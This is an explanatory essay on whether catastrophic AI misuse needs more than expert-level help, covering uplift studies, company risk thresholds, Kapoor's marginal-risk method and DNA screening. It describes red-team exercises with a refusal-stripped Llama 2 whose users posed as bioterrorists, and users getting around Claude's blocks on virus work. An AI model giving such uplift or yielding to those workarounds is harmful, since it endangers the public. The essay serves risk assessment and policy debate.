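# Does catastrophic AI misuse require more than expert-level assistance?

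## The question and the terms it turns on

Catastrophic AI misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to do harm on a very large scale. Most writing about it concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks, and much of the disagreement is about how capable a system has to be before the danger becomes serious.

Two hypothetical AI models illustrate the disagreement. The first lets a biology student learn what a trained virologist already knows, at any hour and with as many follow-up questions as the student likes. The second lets a trained virologist do something no virologist has yet managed. Few people doubt that the second would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but people disagree about the first. Some think that putting existing expertise within reach of many more people is enough for a catastrophe. Others think that a lack of expertise either hasn't held attackers back or has mattered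 less than a lack of materials, hands-on skill and willingness to cause such harm.

### The baker, the cookbook and the tutor

A harmless example illustrates most of the terms. Suppose a hundred people who have never baked try to make a sourdough loaf from a good cookbook, and ten of them produce something edible. Another hundred have the same cookbook and a tutor on the telephone, and twenty-five succeed. The *baseline* is what people can already do without the new help, which here is ten in a hundred. *Uplift* is how much better a person does the same task with the help than without it. Researchers run this comparison with an AI system in place of the tutor and web search in place of the cookbook. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as people with a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) doing better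 than people who have only the internet.

If a tutor raises a baker's successes from 10 loaves per hundred to 25, the gain is 15 loaves, or a factor of 2.5. Raising them from one to four would be a larger factor but a gain of only three loaves, so it matters which figure a writer reports. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate at on-screen biology tasks as novices without one, but that ratio alone does not show how often they were right. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) call an uplift "material" only if it is both statistically significant and of meaningful size. Their non-experts wrote attack plans, which specialists then graded. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI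 in a real biological laboratory* (2025), however, stresses how wide the gap is between describing a dangerous design with an AI system's help and carrying it out in a laboratory.

How much a model appears to help can also depend on the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common. Gupta and colleagues compare it with a present-day search engine and other public sources. A developer who compared each new model only with last year's might find a small increase every time, while the total increase since 2021 kept growing. A sceptic can object that a fixed 2021 baseline attributes to the newest model help that anyone could already get from an older one.

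*Marginal risk* is the risk that a technology adds to society beyond what was already there. Writers often confuse it with uplift. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made it central to the debate over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's oversight. In the baking example, the tutor's uplift is fifteen loaves for every hundred people who try, but the amount of extra bread in the town also depends on how many people try and whether the shops will sell them yeast. If ten thousand people try, the tutor adds about fifteen hundred loaves. If only two try, the tutor probably adds none. If the shops refuse to sell to strangers, the tutor adds none, however good the teaching. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want analysts to set out the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences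 before claiming that a model adds any risk, and then to say how easily defenders could respond and what the analysis assumes. They assessed seven earlier studies of misuse against this standard and found the analysis incomplete in six.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, define *tacit knowledge* as "skills and intuitive insights that individuals possess but find difficult to document or teach". They also relay a division of it into three kinds. The first is merely unwritten, such as how a baker adjusts for a damp day, which she could explain if asked. The second is physical, such as knowing by feel when dough has had enough kneading. The third belongs to a team, such as a bakery's night shift in which nobody could run the place alone. A tutor on the telephone can teach a good deal of the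 first kind but much less of the second. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, grant that a recipe book will not produce a great chef, but argue that a novice who gets repeated feedback might become "good enough". A large part of the dispute is about how much skill is enough for someone who wants to do harm and does not care about elegance.

### Four levels of help

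The lowest level of help is no better than search. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties on AI risk. Its lowest CBRN tier covers models that offer "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, as well as models that give minor help to experts.

The next level up is help that serves novices better than search does. A baking tutor at this level can say which of six contradictory recipes to trust and guess why the loaf collapsed, but is not a professional and sometimes gets things wrong. With this help, more novices succeed, or they fail less badly. Zhang and colleagues found at least this level of help on the on-screen tasks they tested.

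Expert-level assistance is help as good as a trained specialist would give on problems that specialists already know how to solve. Gupta and colleagues define it as teaching that is as accurate, clear and deep as that of someone with a doctorate in the field who is used to explaining hard technical subjects to outsiders. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry is similar. A model crosses it by giving a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help towards creating *known* threats.

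Beyond-expert assistance lets users do what no human specialist can yet do, as when the tutor devises a bread that no baker has ever made. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold partly fits this definition, because a model crosses it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. But a model also crosses it if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole engineering of a threat with no human involved, even if the threat is already known. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which the company revised in May 2026. If ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, is accurate, the test is now whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of such a weapon. This test is hard to classify, because a model that only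 equals the best specialists gives expert-level help, yet the weapon would be new.

A model's level of assistance also depends on the user, the field and what its developer allows. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI says o1-preview can't meaningfully help novices make chemical and biological weapons*, notes that OpenAI found o1-preview significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. That left open whether it could help a novice, who would probably also need coaching through the hands-on work. OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model released to approved organisations on 30 October 2026, as High in biology and chemistry but Critical in cybersecurity. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, and differs only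 in what it will answer and who can use it. On one test of knowledge about biological risks, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%.

### Which level a catastrophe needs

People who think modest help is enough set the threshold at better-than-search help for novices, or at most at expert-level help. They argue that small increases in each person's chance of success add up across enough people. OpenAI's framework leans toward this view. It requires safeguards at the High level, before any beyond-expert ability appears, because OpenAI expects attacks to become more likely and more frequent as more people gain access to known threats. In biology, though, the framework mentions millions of deaths only at the Critical level.

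The claim that current models add little to what already exists is about what the models can do, not how much help an attacker would need to cause a catastrophe. Someone can believe that today's chatbots offer little more than a search engine and also that a real expert tutor would be deadly. But some people who make the claim also think an attacker would need a lot of help. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) gives as one reason for calm about cyberattacks that models are poor at inventing attacks unlike those in their training data, which existing defences would find harder to catch. By that reasoning, models become seriously dangerous when they can invent new attacks. For biology, the paper points to the specialised and monitored materials an attacker would need, which written advice can't supply, however good it is. The premise about cyberattacks no longer holds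 for the best models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that Astra, if suitably equipped, could discover unreported flaws and work out attacks on them, against many strongly defended systems and without a human directing it from one stage to the next.

A third group worries less about novices than about people who already have laboratories and training. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, takes this view in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of Guardian reporting. She says AI amplifies the expertise such people already have rather than removing the need for it. It is harder to say how much assistance they would need, because even modest help may matter a good deal to someone who lacks only one piece.

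### How large, and by whose hand

Definitions of "catastrophic" vary widely, even among OpenAI's own documents. The first version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, defines catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or the severe harm or death of many people, including human extinction. The 2025 version uses the term "severe harm", which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy newer laws in California and the European Union, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Gupta and colleagues used scenarios with at least 100 casualties.

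If "catastrophic" includes attacks that kill fifty people, the answer is clearly no, because attackers have killed that many with bombs and guns many times, without AI or special expertise. The question is open only at a larger scale, so "catastrophic misuse" here means people deliberately using an AI system to kill or gravely injure thousands, or to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

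The word "deliberately" excludes accidents, such as a pathogen escaping because a well-meaning scientist followed bad advice from a chatbot. The word "people" excludes autonomous action, in which an AI system takes harmful steps that nobody asked for. Misuse and autonomous action call for different remedies. OpenAI, for example, keeps one list of safeguards against malicious users and another against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. Autonomous action involving biological weapons is so far hypothetical. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started such a project on its own.

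Misuse can be hard to distinguish from legitimate work from the outside, because the difference depends on intention. Digi24 describes five cases, reported by Anthropic in September 2026, in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Anthropic's Claude chatbot for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some found ways around Claude's restrictions after it blocked their first requests, which Anthropic took as a warning sign. But legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, and a conversation log does not show what the user meant to do.

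None of this requires a view on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Kapoor and colleagues set takeover scenarios aside in a footnote, and their argument doesn't depend on them. People who think language models only rearrange their training data may still be alarmed about misuse, because the modest-help argument mostly needs a model that can rearrange textbooks for a beginner. It is also possible to expect superintelligence within a few years and think the present danger from misuse is slight, because attackers still have to get materials and work with them. Even beyond-expert help falls well short of superintelligence, since a system could find software flaws that no human had noticed and still be unable to run a shop.

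### From 2023 to 2026

The current debate developed over about three years. In October 2023 researchers at MIT reported on what a malicious user could learn about pandemic pathogens from open-weight models, and urged policymakers to keep such models from spreading. Kapoor and his co-authors, in a summary of their paper, Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), criticised the researchers for not comparing the models with the internet. In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published such a comparison and found that the models gave no statistically significant advantage. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", but Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either result as conclusive. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025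 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level. In February 2026 *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a laboratory trial of 153 people in which mid-2025 models did not substantially raise the number of novices who completed complex procedures. Seven months later OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

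## The case that modest help to many people is enough

The concern that many people with ordinary skills could do more harm than a few experts predates chatbots. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that an atomic bomb could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the imagined world, he thinks, "nihilists, extortionists, revanchists" and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. The imagined bomb is no more powerful than the real one, and does more damage only because more people can build it.

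Bostrom calls people who would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer badly for it the "apocalyptic residual". The number needed to ruin a civilisation depends on how much harm each can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend the year making a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would be gone within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. He leaves open whether technology will ever reach that point, but thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that it won't.

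Three other writers have carried this reasoning into biology and then into AI. Kevin Esvelt is a biologist at MIT and a co-founder of SecureBio, Jonas Sandbrink wrote on the subject at Oxford, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Put together, their argument goes like this:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Most of them lack the skill, and most people with the skill lack the wish.
3. AI gives skill, or a usable substitute for it, to people who have the wish.
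4. Some harms spread by themselves or copy at no cost, so one success is enough.
5. A small rise in each person's chance of success, over many people, can therefore make a catastrophe likely.

### The argument in its holders' words

In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Esvelt (2022) gives rough estimates of who might want a pandemic weapon. He lists fewer than 15 powerful nations, fewer than 10 rogue states, and more than a thousand each of what he calls extremists and zealots. Extremists want a weapon as leverage. Threats don't deter zealots, because they want to use it. The zealots include cultists who want to kill everyone, radicals who hope to bring down industrial civilisation, and the few mass shooters disciplined enough to train in the life sciences. In its introduction to an interview with Esvelt, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours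 reported his view that people who want to destroy all human life are more common than one might think.

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gives the fullest statement of the claim that people who want to cause mass destruction rarely have the skill to do it. He writes that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two may even be "negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a steady temperament and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner, who has none of these, can carry out a school shooting but probably can't start a pandemic.

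Amodei fears that AI will give the loner a virologist's ability without changing what the loner wants. He is thinking mainly of interactive help, like a patient technical support expert guiding a non-technical person through a computer repair, rather than a model that prints out a recipe. The help would probably last weeks or months. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, had already distinguished language models, which he thought might lower the barriers for non-experts, from biological design tools, AI systems for designing things such as proteins. He expected the two together to increase the maximum possible harm as well, but the modest-help argument requires only the lower barriers.

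Viruses are the main example of a harm that spreads by itself. Esvelt notes that COVID-19 showed even a fairly mild pandemic virus can kill more people than any nuclear device. Malicious software is also very easy to copy, but Amodei ranks it as a lesser threat because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up.

If *n* people each make one attempt, and each has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In an invented example where a thousand people each have a one in ten thousand chance, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5%. Tripling each person's chance raises the total to about 26%, although each person still has only a 0.03% chance of succeeding. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood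 of success" in several relevant areas. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk of a major attack is serious when "added up across millions of people and a few years of time".

### The 2023 exercises at MIT

Two exercises at MIT were the first attempts to show AI narrowing the gap between wanting to cause harm and having the skill to do it, and Esvelt was an author of both papers. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe a class in which people with no science training formed three groups of three or four and spent an hour questioning chatbots about causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how scientists obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would put pandemic agents within reach of people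 with little or no laboratory training as soon as someone credibly identified such agents. They conceded that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through causing a pandemic, and they called their work a "qualitative classroom exercise" with no detailed records, which relied on what the groups reported at the end of the hour.

A few months later Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, ran a larger exercise with 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each questioned two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model: the ordinary one and one called "Spicy", which had lost its tendency to refuse. The participants posed as bioterrorists, stated their intentions openly, and tried to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers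 chose that virus because existing immunity makes it unlikely to cause a pandemic now.

After one to three hours, no participant had everything on the researchers' checklist, though one came very close. The ordinary version of the model refused nearly all openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful, but it also invented facts and references, and people lost a good deal of time chasing them.

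Neither exercise had a group that worked with a search engine alone. Gopal and colleagues compared one model with another, which can show what happens when a model loses its safeguards but not whether the model without safeguards is any better than a library. Their participants could also search the web, as could the students in the earlier class, so we can't tell how much either group learned from the chatbots. The blogger 1a3orn made this criticism in *Propaganda or Science*, after checking every biosecurity citation in a prominent policy paper on open-weight models. Apart from statements by Anthropic, which rested on data that outsiders couldn't see, the only evidence 1a3orn found was a single experiment without a control group.

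Another difficulty with the larger exercise is that its finding depends on the user already having some expertise. Gopal and colleagues report that the altered model could guide a user along the easiest route in half an hour, provided the user could recognise and ignore its false answers.

Gopal and colleagues reply that they were arguing about future models, which they expected to know more and make up less. That expectation was reasonable and has largely come true. But their argument then depends on the forecast, and testing people for one to three hours with Llama 2 adds little support for it. The 2024 studies with a search-only group were a better test of the models of their day.

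### Does the wish for harm run against skill?

Amodei supports the negative correlation with a character sketch and a few exceptions, which he thinks became famous because they are so unusual. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people.

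Esvelt draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same cult. Seiichi Endo, a graduate-trained virologist, joined Aum in 1987 and started its biological weapons programme in 1990. Esvelt takes this as strong evidence that people with the skill, money and intent may exist today too, and he expects a modern Kaczynski would train in virology. If he is right, a few determined people acquire the skill because they intend harm, so for them skill and intent are positively correlated.

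The argument doesn't need a negative correlation between skill and the wish to cause mass death. Esvelt estimates that about 30,000 people with doctorates have the laboratory skills that concern him. The estimate starts with the roughly 2,500 doctorates in virology that the United States awarded over twenty years. At least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields can do the same work, which brings the total to about 10,000, and the country trains about a third of such scientists worldwide. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants mass death, and that the wish is as common among virologists as among everyone else. The expected number of willing people among the 30,000 is 0.03, so there are probably none. If AI brought a hundred million people to the same level, about a hundred of them would be willing. The increase comes from the small number of people who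 have the skills now, and a negative correlation would only make the starting figure smaller.

This calculation assumes that people act alone, but a cult needs only one virologist. It also assumes that a tutor can teach all of a scientist's skill. Amodei's scientist is disciplined as well as knowledgeable, and the work depends partly on that discipline. Amodei writes of AI "essentially making everyone a PhD virologist", yet he grants that most disturbed individuals may not have the patience for a process that takes months, even with an AI system guiding them. A chatbot can't do much about their lack of patience, so it may close less of the gap than his phrase suggests.

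Endo's case is a problem for the view that expert-level help is enough. He was a trained virologist with a well-resourced organisation behind him, yet Aum never used a contagious agent. Amodei says that making or obtaining one was beyond the abilities of even these people. It is not obvious that a loner with expert-level AI help would succeed where Endo failed. Amodei replies that advances in molecular biology have since lowered the barrier a great deal. Sandbrink suggests instead that Endo may have misunderstood something basic about the agent he was working on, and that a chatbot would have corrected him, but presents this only as a hypothesis.

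Esvelt reports that a typical advance in biotechnology takes about five years to reach undergraduates and 12 or 13 to reach high-school students. The gap between wanting to cause a catastrophe and having the skill to do it was therefore already narrowing without chatbots, and part of any further narrowing will not be due to them.

### Would unskilled attackers choose biology?

Someone with no training who wants to hurt people can use a gun, a vehicle or a home-made bomb, without a laboratory or months of work. Amodei calls a version of this argument the best objection to his view and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. Even a weapon that is useful in principle may not attract the people who could now use it. Pathogens are quite likely to infect the attacker, are hard to aim at anyone in particular, and don't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people.

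He still thinks this "very flimsy protection to rely on". The motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none, and some attackers have already used chatbots, though not for biology. Terrorists with a cause are often willing to put in the time, as the hijackers of September 2001 were. He thinks that sooner or later someone will want to kill as many people as possible, that this motive would draw them towards biology, and that it has to happen only once.

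This reply is a fair reason to prepare, but it changes who the argument is about. Disturbed loners are numerous, unskilled and, by Amodei's own account, mostly impatient. Organised terrorists are patient, but there are far fewer of them, and they can recruit a scientist or send a member to university. The argument is strongest for people who are both unskilled and persistent, and nobody in this literature has shown that there are many of them. The phrase "sooner or later" also gives no timescale, so it could mean three years or three hundred.

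The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. People in the technology world often warn of this trend in guns, bombs, germs or hacking, but Hanson has yet to see anyone produce a data series that shows it for any of these. Esvelt's position implies that no such series would exist yet. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) put the number of actors with access to a credible pandemic-class weapon at zero, as far as anyone knew, and the number likely to get one in the near future at thousands. On that view, the historical record would show no increase until a sudden jump. That may well be right, but historical evidence can't refute such a claim, so support for it has to come from elsewhere.

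### Many users or many attackers?

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but *n* in the formula counts only those who make a serious attempt. With ten attempts instead of a thousand, and the same invented odds, tripling each person's chance raises the total chance from 0.1% to 0.3%. Amodei's "millions of people" are those who would have access. Even that group is narrower than it sounds, because in January 2026 he thought models were approaching the point where they could take someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process.

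Bostrom uses the law of large numbers to argue that some users will be attackers. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do terrible things, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, so among enough people somebody will. He adds that a first attack would make others more likely, since everyone would then know it was possible. The argument is convincing for a bomb that takes an afternoon to build, but if the work takes a year, the motive has to last that long, and many of the motives he lists, such as curiosity, probably wouldn't.

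AI might also raise the number of attempts by making success look closer than it is. Sandbrink argued that if AI laboratory assistants make a feat seem more achievable, more people may try it, which raises the chance that one succeeds. 1a3orn asked why chatbots in particular would give that impression when online videos and textbooks could do the same. The objection has some force, although a video doesn't answer questions or offer encouragement.

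The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently. If every attacker has to get past the same obstacle, such as a supplier who refuses to sell, a thousand attempts may be no more likely to succeed than one. Esvelt's proposals therefore concentrate on obstacles that everyone would meet. He estimates that secure, universal screening of orders for synthetic DNA could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, far more than enough to offset a doubling or tripling from AI. Amodei supports a legal requirement to screen, though the United States had no such federal rule when he wrote, and he regards screening as a complement to safeguards on models. If a single widely available model removed a shared obstacle, however, all the attempts would become more likely to succeed at the same time.

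### How capable the AI system has to be

The five premises don't require an AI system to know anything that no specialist knows. The loner has to reach the virologist's level, which people have already reached. Amodei separately worries that a much more capable system might help someone create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules that perhaps nothing on Earth could digest. That would take beyond-expert assistance, but the modest-help argument doesn't depend on it.

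This case depends on specialists already knowing of a virus that would cause a pandemic, because an AI that knows only what they know couldn't otherwise help anyone start one. In 2022 Esvelt wrote that there was no credible example of such a virus. A year later Gopal and colleagues agreed, except for smallpox, which they judged largely out of reach for anyone but a state. They put the chance that the 1918 virus would fail to spread at about 95%. Soice and colleagues attributed the chatbots' failure to guide anyone to a pandemic more to this gap in public knowledge than to the chatbots themselves.

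Esvelt expects well-meaning scientists to make the new discoveries that a pandemic attack would need. Several research programmes were looking for animal viruses that could cause pandemics, and planned to publish them so that others could prepare. Once scientists have done this, he argues, expert-level help is enough to spread the ability to cause a pandemic. If they don't, an attacker who wants a pandemic needs beyond-expert help. An attack could kill thousands without causing a pandemic, so smaller catastrophes don't depend on such a discovery.

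If AI help stays at the level of a search engine, the premise that AI gives skill to people who wish to do harm fails. Anyone with a browser already had that much help, and the skill and the wish still stayed separate. The other premises could still be true, but they would describe the world before chatbots. Amodei denies that AI help was ever at that level for long. He says Google never provided certain key steps or the practical know-how, and that by the end of 2023 language models were clearly going beyond it on some steps. In his testimony to the US Senate that year, he said more cautiously that models could fill in some of the missing steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Sandbrink, also in 2023, called it an open question whether models taught such subjects better than a search engine.

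Expert-level help could still change little if lack of knowledge isn't what stops people. 1a3orn argues that if lack of knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty of building a biological weapon, language models would add only marginally to the danger. Shares of difficulty can mislead, though, because an attacker has to get through every stage, so the chances at each stage multiply. Suppose that lack of knowledge stops nine attackers in ten, and a good tutor reduces that to seven in ten. Three in ten then get through instead of one, which triples the overall chance of success, however hard the remaining stages are. If lack of knowledge stops only one in ten, even a perfect tutor raises the overall chance by just a ninth.

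Much of this case therefore depends on how often people fail because they lack information that a tutor could give them. In the 2026 laboratory trial, AI help made little difference, which suggests that the main obstacle for those novices, using those models, was something else.

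## The case that current models add little to what already exists

People who doubt that modest help is enough for catastrophic misuse also doubt that today's chatbots change much, though they usually accept that some people want to cause mass harm and that a single success could be terrible. A chatbot can explain a dangerous subject clearly, but so can textbooks, journals and search engines, and an attacker who understands the subject still has to get the materials and work with them. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method based on this doubt for judging any claim that a model makes misuse more likely.

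Open-weight models aren't harmless, since users can train away their refusals, but that doesn't show how much danger a release adds. If a model only repeats what the same person could find in a library, the world is about as dangerous after its release as before.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect. They want anyone who claims that open models add to a risk to go through six steps:

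1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who that person might be and what resources they would have. A lone hacker and a government agency would use the same model differently.
2. **Existing risk.** The analyst estimates how much of this harm people already cause, or could cause, without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing abusive images.
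4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst shows what open models add. The answer may be nothing, if the model repeats Wikipedia or if a filter catches scam emails whoever wrote them. It may be a lot, if the model makes a new harm possible or produces so much harmful material that the police can't keep up.
5. **Ease of defending.** The analyst considers how defenders could respond to the added risk, including by using AI themselves.
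6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states what the conclusion takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will take them up.

The reference point in the fourth step can be older technology or a closed model, which users reach only through its developer. Kapoor and colleagues include closed models partly because people tend to assume they are safe, although users can sometimes get around their safeguards too.

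### Finding flaws in software

Kapoor and colleagues worked through all six steps for one kind of cyber risk, the automated search for flaws in software. The attackers could be individual hackers, small groups or states. They had an advantage before language models existed, because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Well-funded attackers had also used automated search tools for years. Defenders run similar tools on their own software and repair the flaws they find. They also protect systems in layers, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and some pay outsiders to report flaws.

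Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with an open model. Criminals advertised tools that supposedly did this, but it wasn't clear whether the tools relied on open models. A closed model would not obviously have been safer. Its developer can monitor how people use it but can't easily tell attackers from security staff, because a request to find flaws in a program may well come from the company that wrote it.

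They also thought defenders were well placed to respond, because language models were already improving the tools defenders use to test software, and defenders have better access to their own systems than intruders do. They therefore judged the marginal risk to be low. This assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

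The third assumption looks much less safe now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Astra is a closed model, so its rating doesn't show that the 2024 conclusion about open models was wrong at the time. But that conclusion was about far less capable models, and it wouldn't carry over to an open model as capable as Astra. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the risk would change as models and defences did, and they meant the six steps to be repeated.

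### Biology

Kapoor and colleagues analyse biology less fully than other risks, but they cover most of the steps in their framework. They consider the threat that Gopal and colleagues studied with Llama 2, that a model could help someone obtain a pandemic virus. They point out that accurate information about such viruses was already on the internet, so a model's ability to repeat it is weak evidence that the model adds risk. Existing defences included DNA suppliers that screened their orders, mostly voluntarily. For evidence on marginal risk, they could cite the RAND and OpenAI comparisons, which had just come out.

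A footnote adds a more important point, that access to information "might not be a major barrier" to a biological attack. In that case, it may be better to intervene later, for instance when the attacker tries to buy materials.

Sceptics make two separate arguments for calm. The first, that chatbots provide no more knowledge than the web, has held up poorly, at least for the on-screen work that Zhang and colleagues tested. The second, that lack of knowledge isn't what stops people, has held up better so far, with some support from the 2026 laboratory trial. A careful sceptic in 2026 can still make the second argument, but should probably concede that chatbots are now much better than search engines.

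### What the earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk, and a slightly different set of four left out uncertainty and assumptions. The biology study, by Gopal and colleagues, and the cybersecurity study, by Elizabeth Seger and others, also lacked an account of existing risk. Gopal and colleagues also did not discuss how easily defenders could respond.

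A gap of this kind doesn't make a study wrong. Kapoor and colleagues conclude only that such a study can't show, on its own, that open models have made society less safe, though people on both sides have sometimes read them as claiming more.

The same method can also show that models add considerable risk. Kapoor and colleagues found this for open models in the other case they worked through in full, sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made such images with photo-editing software for years, but open models could learn to depict a particular person, took little skill to use and could run on a phone. Images made with them had already harmed many people, and good defences were hard to find.

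That example also shows where the method works best. Fake sexual images are common, so researchers can count cases before and after a new tool appears. They can't do this for engineered pandemics, because there have been none, and the same kind of evidence would come only after a disaster. Kapoor and colleagues concede part of this when they list the method's limits. It covers known kinds of risk, not "unknown unknowns", and it doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the added risk, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether a developer should release one.

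### Stopping misuse away from the model

If a model adds little, restricting it achieves little, and it is better to look for places where an attack is easier to stop. Two of the paper's co-authors, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had already taken this position in late 2023. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, summarised a policy brief they had written with colleagues at Stanford. The brief called the evidence for biological and cyber risks from open models overstated. Where open models were doing real damage, as with sexual images, it recommended acting on the platforms that spread them. One website had let users offer rewards for models that could produce such images of real people, and shutting down such offers does more good than trying to recall the underlying software.

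In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extended the point to misuse in general. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into giving up a password or money. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, because the text itself need not be harmful. The harm depends on who sends it and what happens next. Developers who try to prevent every such use will either block a great deal of honest work or fail to stop determined criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be *downstream*, at the later points an attack has to pass through, such as email filters and web browsers.

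This argument is persuasive for phishing, because society can tolerate a filter that misses one scam in a hundred. But if the harm spreads by itself, one miss may be too many, so someone worried about pandemics will want as many barriers as possible, including in the model itself.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a closed model's refusals stop 90% of would-be attackers and that checks on materials stop 99% of the rest. One in a thousand gets past both. If the same model is released with open weights, users can train away the refusals, and one in a hundred gets through. The open release makes success ten times as likely, even though the checks on materials work just as well.

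A sceptic would answer that refusals stop nine in ten only if those nine can't find the answers elsewhere. If a search engine gives the same answers, refusals stop almost nobody and the open release adds almost no risk. The disagreement about where to put defences therefore depends on the marginal risk and on whether the downstream barriers exist, and in biology the main one is unfinished.

### Checking orders for DNA

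Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies, and some laboratories now have benchtop machines that make it on site. *Screening* means comparing each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the customer learned biology from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctoral supervisor, so it appeals to people who think the model is the wrong place to intervene.

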